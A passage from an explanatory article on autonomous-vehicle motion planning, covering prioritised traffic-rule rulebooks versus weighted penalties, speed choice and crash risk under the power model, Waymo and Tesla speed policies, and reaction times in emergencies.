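When every rule has its own rank, the comparison works like alphabetical order. The planner compares two trajectories on the top rule and moves to the next only if they tie. A gain on a lower rule therefore cannot make up for a worse result on a higher one. If one trajectory comes closer to a collision than another, the planner rejects it regardless of how many minutes it would save.

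Not every rule has to be ranked against every other. *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) gives an example in which avoiding a collision clearly outranks using the indicator correctly, but the safety of property and the safety of animals could stay unranked relative to each other. Censi and colleagues see this as an advantage because a regulator could fix the few priorities that matter most and leave manufacturers to settle the rest, or countries could share a basic rulebook and add their own rules. Adding a rule at the bottom never reverses a choice the rulebook had already settled, because it only breaks ties, but adding one higher up can.

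In 2019 nuTonomy's production software had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200 rules in about a dozen priority groups. They put human safety at the top and considered the order of the other groups open to debate. They thought the priorities that concern safety and liability should be set in regulation after a public discussion, rather than by engineers.

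### Scoring the cyclist

In the example of the cyclist on the road with a double solid line, the car's choice depends heavily on the order of the rules. Suppose the line continues for another kilometre, the oncoming lane is clear, and the car's own lane is just wide enough to pass the cyclist at 0.6 metres without touching the line. One rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, another forbids crossing the line, and a third penalises lost time. If the car follows the cyclist at 13 km/h instead of driving at 50 km/h, it loses 3.4 minutes per kilometre. Staying behind, passing within the lane and crossing the line all avoid a collision, so they tie on the rule against collisions.

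| Option | Clearance shortfall | Width of car over the line | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay behind | 0 | 0 | 3.4 min |
| Squeeze past at 0.6 m | 0.9 m | 0 | 0 |
| Cross the line, pass at 1.5 m | 0 | 0.9 m | 0 |

If clearance ranks first, the line second and time third, the planner first rejects squeezing past the cyclist. Staying behind and crossing the line tie on clearance, so the planner applies the line rule and keeps the car behind. The car stays there until the line ends or the cyclist turns off, even if that takes ten kilometres, because lost time counts only between options that tie on both other rules.

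If the order is clearance, time, line, the planner still rejects squeezing past, but now lost time decides and the car crosses the line.

Censi and colleagues ran a similar comparison with a stationary vehicle on nuTonomy's research platform, a converted Renault Zoe. They gave top priority to not getting blocked, so waiting was never the best option. When clearance ranked second, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to leave enough room, but when lane-keeping ranked second, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close. Ranking lane-keeping above clearance in this way would mean passing a cyclist at 0.6 metres. However, the rule against getting blocked would apply to a moving cyclist only if engineers counted very slow traffic as a blockage.

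Ranking the time rule above the solid-line rule lets the car pass the cyclist, but the car would also cross a solid line to save a single second, or to get past a lorry driving only slightly below the limit. A threshold can prevent some of this. Suppose the time rule ignores the first minute of any delay. If the line lasts only 200 metres, following the cyclist delays the car by 41 seconds, which scores zero. Staying and crossing then tie on time, so the choice depends on the line rule and the car stays behind the cyclist. If the line lasts a full kilometre, the delay is 205 seconds, which scores 145, and the car crosses.

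A written exception makes a smaller change. The order stays at clearance, line, time, but the line rule no longer applies when the car is behind a cyclist travelling below 10 mph (16 km/h) and can see that the oncoming lane will stay clear for the whole manoeuvre:

$$\mathbf{G}\big(\text{solid line}\wedge\neg(\text{slow cyclist}\wedge\text{clear ahead})\rightarrow\neg\text{cross}\big)$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means "and", and $\neg$ means "not". Under this rule, crossing scores zero on both the line rule and the clearance rule, so it ties with staying behind and wins because it loses less time. The car still waits behind a lorry or a cyclist doing 20 km/h, and in the original Delft scenario, where it cannot detect a safe place to pass. Legislators would still have to decide whether such an exception is justified, but they can tell which manoeuvres this one allows by reading it, which is much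 harder with a new order of priority.

The clearance figure is also a choice. Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, point out that a car can pass a cyclist legally and still intimidate them. They recommend simulating such encounters during design, showing the simulations to the people affected and revising the rules based on their responses. Cyclists might mention splashing or noise, which a rule about distance alone would not cover.

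### Why weights give a different answer

A planner could instead multiply each score in the table by a weight, add up the results and choose the option with the lowest total. Suppose the weights are 100 per metre of missing clearance, 50 per metre over the line and 10 per lost minute. The total is then 34 for staying behind, 45 for crossing the line and 90 for squeezing past, so the car stays behind. If the line lasts two kilometres, the total for staying behind rises to 68 and the car crosses.

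Now suppose oncoming traffic rules out crossing the line, which lasts three kilometres. The penalty for staying behind is 102 and the penalty for squeezing past is still 90, so the car passes the cyclist at 0.6 metres. If the weight on clearance were doubled, the car would still squeeze past when the line was more than five kilometres long. If a rulebook ranked clearance highest, the car would stay behind however long the line was.

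Halder, Kiltz and colleagues (2026) point out in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* that, in general, no weights are large enough to reproduce a strict order of priority. Such weights do exist in special cases, for example when a trajectory can only keep or break each rule, with no degrees in between. Halder and colleagues also note that suitable weights vary greatly between situations and take a lot of tuning. *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks* (2026) explains that using a weighted sum amounts to giving all the rules in a rulebook equal rank.

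Applied literally, a strict order makes the planner reject a trajectory that leaves the cyclist one millimetre less than the required clearance in favour of one that delays the passenger by an hour. Lower rules matter only when trajectories tie on the higher ones, and scores that vary continuously hardly ever tie exactly, so the top few rules could decide almost everything. Thresholds also help here, because the clearance rule scores zero at 1.5 metres and above, so the planner doesn't sacrifice anything else to gain another centimetre.

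### When no trajectory satisfies every rule

If traffic rules are hard constraints and every trajectory breaks at least one, the planner has no trajectory it can choose. Minimum-violation planning instead looks for the trajectory that breaks the rules least, in order of priority. Censi and colleagues deliberately do not treat any problem as impossible, because a moving car has to do something even when all its options are bad. Other planners also distribute risk between people, which matters mainly when a collision is unavoidable.

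Halder and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing five trajectories a car could take when a broken-down vehicle blocks its lane. The worst hits something, so it breaks the top rule. Another avoids a collision and makes the most progress, but never returns to its lane. The best makes similar progress and does return. It breaks a rule by leaving the lane for a while, but staying would have left the car stuck behind the broken-down vehicle.

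Finding the best trajectory under strictly ranked rules takes a lot of computing. The usual method finds the lowest possible violation of the top rule, turns that result into a constraint, and repeats the process for the next rule. A planner with 15 separately ranked rules would have to solve 15 optimisation problems for each plan.

Halder and colleagues' method solves only one. It rounds each violation to one of a limited number of levels and combines the levels into a single number, with the most important rule first. In decimal digits, staying behind the cyclist might become 007, crossing the line 060 and squeezing past 600. The method picks the trajectory with the lowest number. Since the last digit cannot exceed 9, no delay can outweigh even a one-level difference on the line rule. Unlike ordinary weights, this preserves the order of priority, but trajectories that differ by less than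 one level may count as equal.

Other engineers accept weighted penalties to save computing time. Hajieghrary, Walter and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks*, describe a research planner from Torc Robotics, a self-driving lorry company owned by Daimler Truck. The planner sorts nine kinds of rule into four tiers (safety, regulation, comfort and efficiency) and penalises violations in each tier far more heavily than those in the tier below. It plans ten times a second, and a typical plan takes 28 milliseconds to compute. The researchers state that a large enough gain in a lower tier can still outweigh a violation in a higher one. Even avoiding collisions is a soft constraint, and only physical limits such as maximum braking are hard.

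The penalty also grows with the square of the violation, so small violations add very little. Exceeding the speed limit by 1 km/h incurs a hundredth of the penalty for exceeding it by 10 km/h. In 150 simulated scenes based on recorded traffic, the planner did about as well overall on safety and traffic rules as the recorded human drivers, but its compliance with the speed limit was 2.3 percentage points lower. The planner records how badly it broke each rule in every planning cycle, so an engineer can check afterwards which rules it broke.

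### Changing the order for an emergency vehicle

*ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for testing self-driving software, presents its order of priority only as a reference point because different driving contexts need different priorities. At a busy junction, for example, hesitation can confuse other drivers, so smooth progress may deserve a higher priority. The benchmark includes a procedure that swaps the priorities of groups of rules until the rulebook agrees as closely as possible with people's judgements of sample trajectories. This could show engineers where they have misjudged what people want, but it could also favour speeding if the people judging prefer it.

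In *Normative active inference*, Constant, Albarracin and Friston (2025) simulated a case in which one legal duty overrides another. A car in the left lane, beside a solid or dashed line, may detect the siren of an emergency vehicle that needs it to move right. Their model uses active inference, a neuroscience theory in which an agent chooses actions it expects to lead to observations it prefers. The car has a mild preference for reaching the right lane in normal conditions and a strong one in an emergency. It also has a preference against being honked at, which happens if it crosses a solid line.

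They ran seven versions. With a solid line and no siren, the car stayed in its lane. With a solid line and a siren, it crossed despite the honking. With a dashed line, it crossed with or without a siren. When the line changed from solid to dashed partway through, the car waited for the dashes if there was no siren and crossed before them if there was one. In the last version, the siren also started partway through, and the car again crossed.

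The simulation shows that software can hold two sets of preferences and switch between them when it detects a siren, but not that a car could do this safely in traffic. The simulated road has only four positions, and Constant and colleagues chose the strength of each preference to illustrate the idea. The siren takes priority because they made the preference for moving over in an emergency stronger than the preference against honking, so the model works more like a weighted sum than a strict order of priority. A written exception to the solid-line rule would produce the same behaviour and be easier to check.

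### How well do cars follow the rules?

In a survey of the field, *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025) found that researchers usually start by encoding a subset of the traffic code, such as the rules for motorways, because encoding all of it by hand is so laborious. They also stress that a correctly encoded rule is no use if the car misperceives the scene. Slight alterations to an image can make a neural network mistake a stop sign for a speed-limit sign, and the planner would then apply the wrong rule.

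Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, tried to automate the translation of traffic rules into software with a language model. They divided four Chinese traffic laws and a national standard into 310 provisions and labelled each with the situations it covers, using a list of 227 tags such as "T-intersection". A provision applies to a scene only if the scene has all of its tags. The language model then extracts what the car must and must not do. Without special training, the model tended to add wrong tags, for instance by assuming that any provision about traffic lights concerned an intersection. After training on each tag, its matching accuracy was 0.80 out of 1, compared with 0.51 for the best alternative method.

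The requirements it extracted were less reliable. They scored 0.73 for duties and 0.77 for prohibitions on a measure of word overlap with requirements written by people. Word overlap is also a weak test of legal accuracy, because leaving out a single "not" reverses a rule but barely changes the score. Such a system could help engineers draft rules, but a lawyer would need to check them before they were used to control a car.

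Jian and colleagues then used their method to monitor 20 self-driving systems from research institutions at a national competition in China. The cars drove on real roads while the organisers added virtual traffic to what the cars perceived. A computer in the boot compared each car's movements with the legal requirements for that scene, and experts confirmed the violations it reported. More than half of the systems failed to give way to road users with priority, such as emergency vehicles, oncoming traffic at junctions without signals or pedestrians on crossings. 85% of the systems crossed lane markings illegally, for example by crossing double solid lines or changing lanes across solid white ones.

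These rates are a poor guide to how often the systems would break the law in ordinary driving, because the team designed the 15 scenarios to provoke violations. They also do not apply to commercial robotaxis, which were not in the test. But the same kinds of error appeared in systems from many teams, which suggests a common cause. Jian and colleagues think that many systems represent other road users only as physical objects to avoid, without recording who has priority. Such a planner treats an empty lane beyond a solid line as free space. This explanation fits the results, but it is an inference from how the cars drove, not from their software.

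### Rules for learned planners

If the planner is a trained neural network, it has no list of rules that engineers can edit or reorder. It learns mostly from recordings of human drivers, who often follow too closely if the figures from Esterle and colleagues are roughly right. Engineers can make violations rarer by penalising them during training, but this does not rule them out. After a violation, there is also no record of which rule took priority over which.

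When Lin and colleagues added three German traffic rules to the instructions of a language model that chose a car's manoeuvres, its first choices were safe only slightly more often. They therefore put the rules into a separate check that runs after the model suggests manoeuvres.

In their system, SanDRA, the language model ranks three manoeuvres, such as "accelerate and move to the right lane". For each one, the checker calculates every position the car could reach over the next few seconds. It removes the positions that other vehicles might occupy and those that would break a traffic rule. If no positions remain at any moment in that period, the checker rejects the manoeuvre and tries the next. If it rejects all three, the car follows a backup plan that brings it to a safe state, such as a standstill.

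Lin and colleagues tested this with the instruction "drive faster" as a simulated car approached a junction in a German town. The language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, first suggested accelerating into the right lane. Its second suggestion was to move there at a steady speed. The checker rejected both because they led to a collision. The third suggestion, slowing down in the current lane, was safe but could not satisfy two traffic rules at once. The car was already going too fast to restore a safe distance without braking abruptly, and German law forbids abrupt braking without good reason. The backup plan therefore stopped the car. A rulebook would have resolved this conflict by ranking safe distance above smooth braking.

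The checker worked well in simulated motorway traffic. DiLu, an earlier language-model driver, finished between 53% and 93% of its runs without a collision, depending on the number of lanes and the density of traffic. SanDRA finished every run when its checker allowed for everything that other vehicles might do. But in the lightest traffic, adding the three traffic rules to the check reduced the distance the car covered from 114 metres to 86 and raised the share of time it spent in emergency braking from 4% to 26%. Much of that braking happened because most simulations started with the car too close to the vehicle in front. The check took about 0.03 seconds on average, while GPT-4o took more than five seconds to choose its manoeuvres.

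The guarantee holds only if the car perceives the other vehicles correctly and they behave within the limits the checker assumes. It also covers only three rules, whereas Censi and colleagues estimated that a complete set would need about 200. With more rules, the checker could reject more manoeuvres and make the car stop more often.

Engineers could reduce those stops by using a rulebook to rank the network's trajectories when none of them satisfies every rule. Ranking requires only a set of trajectories and a way to score their violations, so it works regardless of how the planner produced them. But the car can choose only from the trajectories the network generates. If none of them involves waiting behind the cyclist, then even with a well-ordered rulebook the car can only pick the least harmful way to pass.

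## How should an automated vehicle choose its speed?

A speed limit only rules out the speeds above it. The planner still has to choose a speed within the limit, and unlike the decision to cross a solid line, this choice arises throughout every trip.

Choosing a vehicle's speed is an ethical choice because it shifts time, comfort and risk between people. When the car drives faster, the passenger gets all of the time saved but bears only part of the added risk, and she is protected by a seat belt and airbags. A child at the kerb has no such protection and gains nothing from the passenger's earlier arrival. When the car drives slower, the passenger and the drivers behind her lose time. Rune Elvik, of the Institute of Transport Economics in Oslo, concluded in his 2009 review *The power model of the relationship between speed and road safety* that roads need speed limits because letting drivers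 choose their speed freely is unlikely to lead to the best outcomes.

### Average speed and fatal crashes

The usual formula for the risk comes from the Swedish researcher Göran Nilsson, who tested it in his thesis, *Traffic Safety Dimensions and the Power Model* (2004). If the average speed of traffic on a road changes from $V_0$ to $V_1$, the number of fatal crashes changes from $Y_0$ to

$$Y_1=Y_0\left(\frac{V_1}{V_0}\right)^4$$

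The exponent is 3 for crashes that kill or seriously injure someone, and 2 for all crashes with injuries. Nilsson based these values on physics. For example, a car's kinetic energy grows with the square of its speed, so a car at 75 mph has a third more energy than one at 65. For small changes in speed, the Global Road Safety Facility's *Speed Management Tool* gives a rule of thumb that 1% more speed means about 4% more fatal crashes.

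For the 20-mile trip used earlier to illustrate a soft speed limit, the formula adds the risk at each speed:

| Average speed | Time for 20 miles | Fatal crashes relative to 65 mph |
|---|---|---|
| 55 mph | 21.8 min | 0.51 |
| 65 mph | 18.5 min | 1.00 |
| 75 mph | 16.0 min | 1.77 |
| 85 mph | 14.1 min | 2.92 |

Driving at 75 mph instead of 65 saves about 2.5 minutes and corresponds to 77% more fatal crashes. Each further 10 mph saves less time than the last and adds more crashes.

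Whether saving 2.5 minutes is worth the added risk depends partly on how rare fatal crashes are. Suppose there is one for every 100 million miles driven at 65 mph. At 75 mph, travellers would save about 30 years of driving time in total for each additional fatal crash. A person killed in middle age loses roughly as much, so the trade might seem fair if only total time mattered. But the time saved is spread over 6.5 million trips, at 2.5 minutes each, and hardly anyone would notice the difference, while the victim loses the rest of their life and may not have been in a car. Philosophers disagree about whether many tiny benefits can ever outweigh a death.

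The planner in that earlier example used an arbitrary penalty for speeding. If it scores risk with Nilsson's formula instead, the cost of each mile is

$$C(v)=\frac{w}{v}+k\,v^4$$

where $w$ is the weight on time and $k$ the weight on risk. The cost is lowest when $v^5=w/4k$, so doubling the weight on time raises the chosen speed by 15%. A car that would have driven at 65 mph now drives at 75 because its passenger is late, and the risk term has risen by 74%.

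More recent estimates suggest that speed matters even more than Nilsson thought. Elvik, Vadeby and colleagues (2019), in *Updated estimates of the relationship between speed and road safety*, combined studies of changes to speed limits or their enforcement. They put the exponent at 5.5 for deaths and 3.9 for injury crashes. The 5.5 isn't directly comparable with Nilsson's 4, because it applies to deaths rather than fatal crashes, and a faster crash tends to kill more people. With an exponent of 5.5, the increase from 65 to 75 mph would mean about 120% more deaths.

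An alternative formula fits their data about as well:

$$Y_1=Y_0\,e^{\beta(V_1-V_0)}$$

with $\beta$ about 0.08 per km/h for deaths. In the power model, slowing from 30 km/h to 20 has the same proportional effect as slowing from 90 to 60, because both are cuts of a third. In the exponential model, the number of km/h matters, so the second change has a much larger effect. Going from 65 to 75 mph would multiply deaths by 3.6.

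The 77% figure deserves little trust and is best read as a rough estimate of the effect. The analysis included only 18 estimates for deaths, and those from the fastest roads implied that slowing traffic from 125 km/h to 95 km/h would almost eliminate deaths, which Elvik and colleagues call implausible. Their preferred values come from roads where traffic started at 95 km/h (59 mph) or less, so applying them to a 65 mph motorway is an extrapolation. Elvik's 2009 review of 115 studies also found that changes in speed had smaller effects in towns than on rural roads.

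### What this means for a single car

The power model relates the average speed of all traffic on a road to the number of crashes there, so it doesn't predict that one car doing 75 mph among others doing 65 is 77% more likely to kill someone.

Three Australian studies compared the speeds of cars that had crashed with those of other cars at the same places. Elvik and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that a driver's own speed affects the chance of a crash in much the same way as average speed does, though perhaps slightly less strongly. They accept Ezra Hauer's objection that the studies did not control for differences between drivers. People who drive fast may also drink more or pay less attention, in which case some of the effect attributed to speed would be due to those habits.

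An automated vehicle doesn't have those habits, so speeding might add less to its risk than the Australian figures suggest. But Elvik and colleagues give a reason why it might add more. A car with emergency braking and stability control may avoid a crash at 50 km/h but not at 55, whereas an older car would have crashed at both speeds. As cars get better at avoiding crashes, a small difference in speed could therefore more often determine whether they crash. For traffic that started at around 55 km/h, exponents rose from about 1.5 in studies from 2004 and 2005 to 6.5 in 2007 and 10.3 in 2015, although these are only a few data points. An automated vehicle could be much safer than a human driver at every speed, and speeding could still increase its risk by a larger percentage.

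The distinction between one car and traffic as a whole also matters less for a large fleet. If a company's cars make up a fifth of the vehicles on a road, its speed policy changes the average speed on that road, so the power model applies directly.

### Keeping up with traffic

In August 2014, Dmitri Dolgov, the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, said that its cars could exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph. He argued that driving more slowly than surrounding vehicles could be dangerous when they were speeding, so the car would accelerate to keep up (BBC's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*). Britain's Department for Transport replied that speed limits "will still apply to driverless cars" (Road Safety GB's *Google's driverless cars designed to exceed speed limit*, 2014).

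Dolgov's argument is about differences in speed. If everyone else is doing 75 mph, a car at 65 makes other drivers brake behind it or change lanes to get past, and each of those manoeuvres could go wrong. At 75 it would cause fewer of them, but it would also need more room to stop and hit harder in a crash. The argument therefore works only if avoiding those manoeuvres reduces the danger by more than the extra speed adds to it.

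Nobody has shown that driving more slowly than the surrounding traffic is dangerous. Elvik (2014), in *Speed and road safety*, reviewed the research and found that accidents are more common where speeds vary more, but that it was not yet possible to model the relationship mathematically. The association may also have other causes, since a road with many junctions has both more varied speeds and more places to crash. Curves on which risk simply rises with speed fitted the reanalysed Australian data well, so there was no clear sign of extra risk for slower cars. But the studies included few very slow cars (one had only four in its lowest speed band, none of which had crashed), so they can't settle the question for motorways.

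If automated vehicles make up a fifth of the traffic and drive at 65 mph while the rest drive at 75, the average speed falls from 75 to 73. Under the power model, this would mean about 10% fewer fatal crashes. The wider spread of speeds might cancel some, all or none of that benefit, and there is no accepted formula for calculating how much.

The argument has no legal basis either, since a speed limit still applies when other drivers exceed it. Many American states forbid driving slowly enough to impede traffic, but California's version exempts drivers who are slow because they are obeying the law.

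A car can also reduce the danger without speeding, by staying in the slow lane or choosing another road. And in towns, the premise that most traffic is speeding is often false. Waymo's *Past the limit* (2023) reports the speeds of surrounding vehicles that its driverless cars recorded over ten days in San Francisco and Phoenix. Depending on the type of road, the vehicles exceeded the limit between 27% and 47% of the time, and by more than 5 mph between 7% and 21% of the time. A car that kept to the limit on those streets would drive much like most of the traffic. The study did not include freeways, where the argument for speeding is strongest.

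Matching traffic also makes speeding harder to reverse. Streetsblog SF's *Waymo May Finally Teach Americans the Speed Limit* (2025) argues that American drivers have turned a rule about enforcement into a rule about behaviour. Because police rarely ticket anyone less than 10 mph over the limit, people treat 40 as the normal speed in a 30 zone. Automated vehicles that copied them would make 40 more normal still. Phil Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who specialises in the safety of automated vehicles, objects that the comparison with human drivers is unfair anyway, because a computer doesn't face a traffic ticket or jail, in Sherwood News' *To speed or not to speed?*

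### What Waymo and Tesla do now

Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, has largely abandoned Dolgov's 2014 policy and says it designs its software to follow speed limits. When it opened its freeway service in November 2025, it said the cars would keep up with traffic, but only up to the limit, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). But eWeek's *Waymo Becomes First to Offer Fully Driverless Freeway Rides* reports that the cars may exceed the limit by a few miles per hour for safety in extraordinary circumstances, and Sherwood News gives changing lanes as an example.

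Understanding AI predicted that this policy could make Waymo's cars much slower than surrounding freeway traffic. Harry Campbell, who runs a newsletter about driverless cars, took one of the first rides in Los Angeles and said the car stayed mainly in the right-hand lanes and never exceeded the 65 mph limit (Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*). The service ran for about a year before Waymo paused it nationwide in November 2026. Sataua (2026) reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that Waymo did so because of a series of incidents in construction zones, not because of slow driving.

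Videos show Tesla's robotaxis, by contrast, driving 5 mph or more above the limit. Supporters with early access to the service defended this as matching the traffic. Tesla did not answer Sherwood News's questions about its policy. NHTSA is reviewing a petition about the speed of Tesla robotaxis in school zones, according to Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*.

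Tesla is more open about its driver-assistance system. *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of its US owner's manual, says that the "Standard" profile adjusts the car's speed "to match the flow of traffic". The default profile, "Sloth", stays under the limit. Earlier versions let drivers set a maximum speed. *特斯拉确认不会恢复FSD用户自定义最高速度功能* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that Tesla removed that setting in 2025 and that its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has indicated it won't return. Owners complain that "Standard" can be too fast and that the profiles change from one software update to the next. Oddly, the driver pays the speeding ticket but can't tell the system never to exceed 65 mph, and so has to watch the speed and intervene.

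The speed setting works differently in Europe, where Tesla has been seeking wider approval for *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*. The Dutch version lets drivers set a maximum speed a fixed percentage above the detected limit, and warns them that they are responsible for the car's speed. In June 2026 the Swedish Transport Administration asked for this feature to be removed and recommended that the EU vote against the system if it was not. The agency argued that letting automated systems "systematically exceed legal speed limits" would undermine both the law and the safety benefits of automation, according to Claims Journal (2026). Three months later, a Belgian road-safety group reported that the system had exceeded the limit in most of the 30 km/h zones it tested around Brussels (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Tesla Full Self-Driving repeatedly exceeded speed limits*).

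### Slowing down for what the car cannot see

Koopman also points out that the right speed depends on the road, the weather and other conditions, so it isn't always the speed limit. For example, a van parked beside a crosswalk may hide a pedestrian, and a car that waits to slow down until its sensors detect someone may be too close to stop.

The simplest policy is to drive slowly enough to stop within the distance the car can see to be clear. If that distance is $d$, the response time is $\rho$ and the braking is $a$, the highest safe speed is

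$$v=\sqrt{a^2\rho^2+2ad}-a\rho$$

With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², a car that can see 10 metres of clear road may drive at 30 km/h, and one that can see 5 metres may drive at 19 km/h. But the person behind the van may step out when the car is only 2 metres away, so the car's speed must also depend on an assumption about how fast he moves. Someone walking at 1.5 metres per second takes two-thirds of a second to cover a one-metre gap between the van and the car's path, and a running child takes about half as long. If an engineer assumes that nobody runs, the car drives faster and puts children at greater risk. Maurer (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, derives a dynamic speed limit for passing parked vehicles from assumptions of this kind, and stresses that such design decisions directly affect the risk to pedestrians.

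Sarah Thornton, an engineer who worked with Chris Gerdes at Stanford, tried to make such judgements explicit through value sensitive design, a method in which designers translate human values into technical specifications, test the result and revise it. *Value Sensitive Design for Autonomous Vehicle Motion Planning* (Thornton, Lewis and colleagues, 2018) names safety, legality and mobility as three values by which the public is likely to judge an automated vehicle.

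Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous Vehicle Speed Control for Safe Navigation of Occluded Pedestrian Crosswalk*, describes an early version in detail. A large vehicle on a two-lane road hides part of a crosswalk. The car's software divides the area ahead into small squares and counts those it cannot see. From this count and its pedestrian detector, it keeps updating the probability that someone is crossing, then chooses a speed between zero and its normal 10 metres per second (36 km/h). It makes the choice by scoring outcomes:

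- Reaching the end of the road earns 100 points.
- Failing to yield to a pedestrian costs 50.
- Driving faster than 6 metres per second (22 km/h) when it can't see anyone crossing costs 5.

These numbers encode value judgments. If the software estimates a 10% chance that someone is crossing, driving on carries an average penalty of 5 points (10% of 50), the same as the penalty for driving too fast. If an engineer raised the 50 to 500, the car would treat a 1% chance the same way.

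Thornton compared this controller in simulation with a simpler one that slows down more when more of the road is hidden. With a pedestrian behind the parked vehicle, the simpler controller slowed down, then sped up again and narrowly missed the person. Thornton's controller slowed to about 2 metres per second and hit nobody, but it got stuck because it crept too close to the parked vehicle to steer around it. When the pedestrian was in plain view, both controllers stopped, although Thornton's only just got round the parked vehicle before stopping. She concluded that the software needed a better model of what the sensor readings imply about a hidden pedestrian.

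Value sensitive design should reveal problems like the car getting stuck, which shows that the first set of numbers gave too little weight to mobility or that the car's assumptions were too pessimistic. Thornton and colleagues tested a version on a real car on a closed course. Thornton's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations* (2018), describes two rounds of design. The method makes the trade-offs visible and easier to revise, but it can't establish that 50 points is the right penalty for failing to yield.

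A speed that is safe in theory can still frighten people. *What is the appropriate speed for an autonomous vehicle?* (Jiang, Worrall and Shan, 2021) describes a controller with three layers: the legal limit, a socially acceptable speed based on how many pedestrians are nearby, and another based on how close they are. In tests, the two lower layers together produced speeds like those of a cautious human driver.

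This caution usually delays the passenger only slightly. Passing a 30-metre blind spot at 20 km/h instead of 50 takes about three seconds longer, plus the time spent braking and accelerating. Driving at 20 km/h along a kilometre of parked cars adds almost two minutes, nearly as much as she would save by speeding for 20 miles on the motorway. A route planner that accounted for these delays might send a passenger in a hurry down a wider road, which would be quicker for her and safer for the people on the narrow one.

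### Should cars be able to speed at all?

The highest speed limit in the United States is 85 mph, on a toll road in Texas, and many ordinary cars can go well over 100. Except on racetracks and the stretches of German autobahn with no limit, an owner can use that extra speed only by breaking the law and endangering other people. Some people therefore argue that manufacturers should limit how fast cars can go. The EU has required speed limiters in heavy lorries for decades.

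A fixed cap would prevent the most extreme speeding but do little to prevent other speeding. According to Tesla's US manual, for example, drivers can switch on the driver-assistance system only below 85 mph. A car limited to that speed can still do 75 mph in a 65 mph zone or 50 mph past a school.

Limiting the car to the local speed limit would do more. The EU has required intelligent speed assistance in all new cars since July 2024. The system works out the current limit from a camera, a map or both. When the driver exceeds it, the system responds with a warning, a vibration, resistance in the accelerator pedal or a gradual reduction in power, depending on the manufacturer's choice. But the driver can override the system by pressing harder on the pedal, or switch it off until the car next starts. California's legislature passed a bill in 2024 that required only a warning at more than 10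 mph over the limit, but the governor vetoed it.

People usually raise three objections to a speed limiter that drivers can't override. The first is that it may misread a sign. This is a serious problem, because a car that picks up a 30 sign from a side road and slows sharply on a motorway could cause a crash. The second is that a driver may need to accelerate out of danger, but such cases are rare and braking is usually the better response. The third is that adults should be free to control their own cars, which is a weak argument where their driving endangers other people.

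These objections are much weaker for an automated vehicle. The passenger isn't driving, so a limiter takes no control away from her, and the software already needs to know the limit. Misread signs remain a problem, but the car can compare the camera's reading with its map and slow down gradually if they disagree. Engineers can also build the limiter into a separate check on the planner, like Waymo's, and explicitly include any exception for emergencies.

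Speed limiters in human-driven cars would also weaken the argument for matching the flow of traffic. If most vehicles on a 65 mph road could not exceed 65, an automated vehicle that obeyed the limit would already be keeping up.

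## How much time does the car have to decide in an emergency?

A child can step in front of a car without warning, even when the car is travelling at a sensible speed. Whether the car can stop in time depends on how far away the child is, how fast the car is going, and how long it takes before the brakes start to slow it. At 30 mph a car covers 13.4 metres every second, so each tenth of a second of delay adds about 1.3 metres to its stopping distance.

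### Where the time goes

The car first has to sense the child. A lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, often turns ten times a second, so up to 0.1 seconds can pass before it sweeps across her. With a camera that takes 30 pictures a second, the delay is at most about 0.03 seconds.

The software then has to detect an object and predict its path. The computing takes under 20 milliseconds in the *Beyond Planning* system. But a program that brakes for everything it detects in a single frame will brake for reflections and plastic bags, so engineers often make it wait for a few more frames before braking.

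Planning takes about 30 milliseconds in the Torc Robotics planner, and Autoware's controller can add about another 30. If a car plans ten times a second, an object detected just too late for one planning cycle may not be taken into account until the next, almost 100 milliseconds later. The brakes then need 100 to 200 milliseconds to build up force.

The table shows totals for a favourable and an unfavourable case, based on these figures and rough values for the sensors and brakes. It does not describe any particular car.

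| Step | Favourable | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | 0.03 s | 0.10 s |
| Recognition and prediction | 0.02 s | 0.20 s |
| Planning | 0.03 s | 0.13 s |
| Control | 0.01 s | 0.03 s |
| Brakes | 0.10 s | 0.20 s |
| Total | 0.19 s | 0.66 s |

Most of the difference comes from waiting for the next planning cycle rather than from computing, so a faster chip would help less than a planner that starts a new cycle as soon as something appears. The language models that Feakins and colleagues tested are far too slow to be part of this process.

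Human drivers are usually slower to react. *How Long Does It Take to Stop?*, Marc Green's 2000 review of braking studies, put the typical response time at 0.7 to 0.75 seconds for drivers who know they will have to brake, about 1.25 seconds for a common signal such as the brake lights of the car ahead, and about 1.5 seconds when something unexpectedly moves into their path.

Waymo's researchers think a single figure for response time is misleading. According to The Robot Report, a robotics trade publication, they measure response time from the moment something surprises the driver, and it depends on how the situation develops. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road has some warning that a child may follow, but has none if a child runs out from behind a van.

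Waymo (2022) used this framework to build a model driver called NIEON, short for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict". It represents a driver who is never drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so it is better than any real population of drivers. In June 2026, Waymo announced a successor, the Reference Driver, which it uses to judge how well its cars avoid crashes (Waymo, 2026). Waymo developed it with Delft University of Technology using active inference, the theory behind Constant and colleagues' siren simulation. Comparing a car with such a model is a harder test than comparing it with average drivers, but the result depends on how well the model represents human surprise.

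### A child 15 metres ahead

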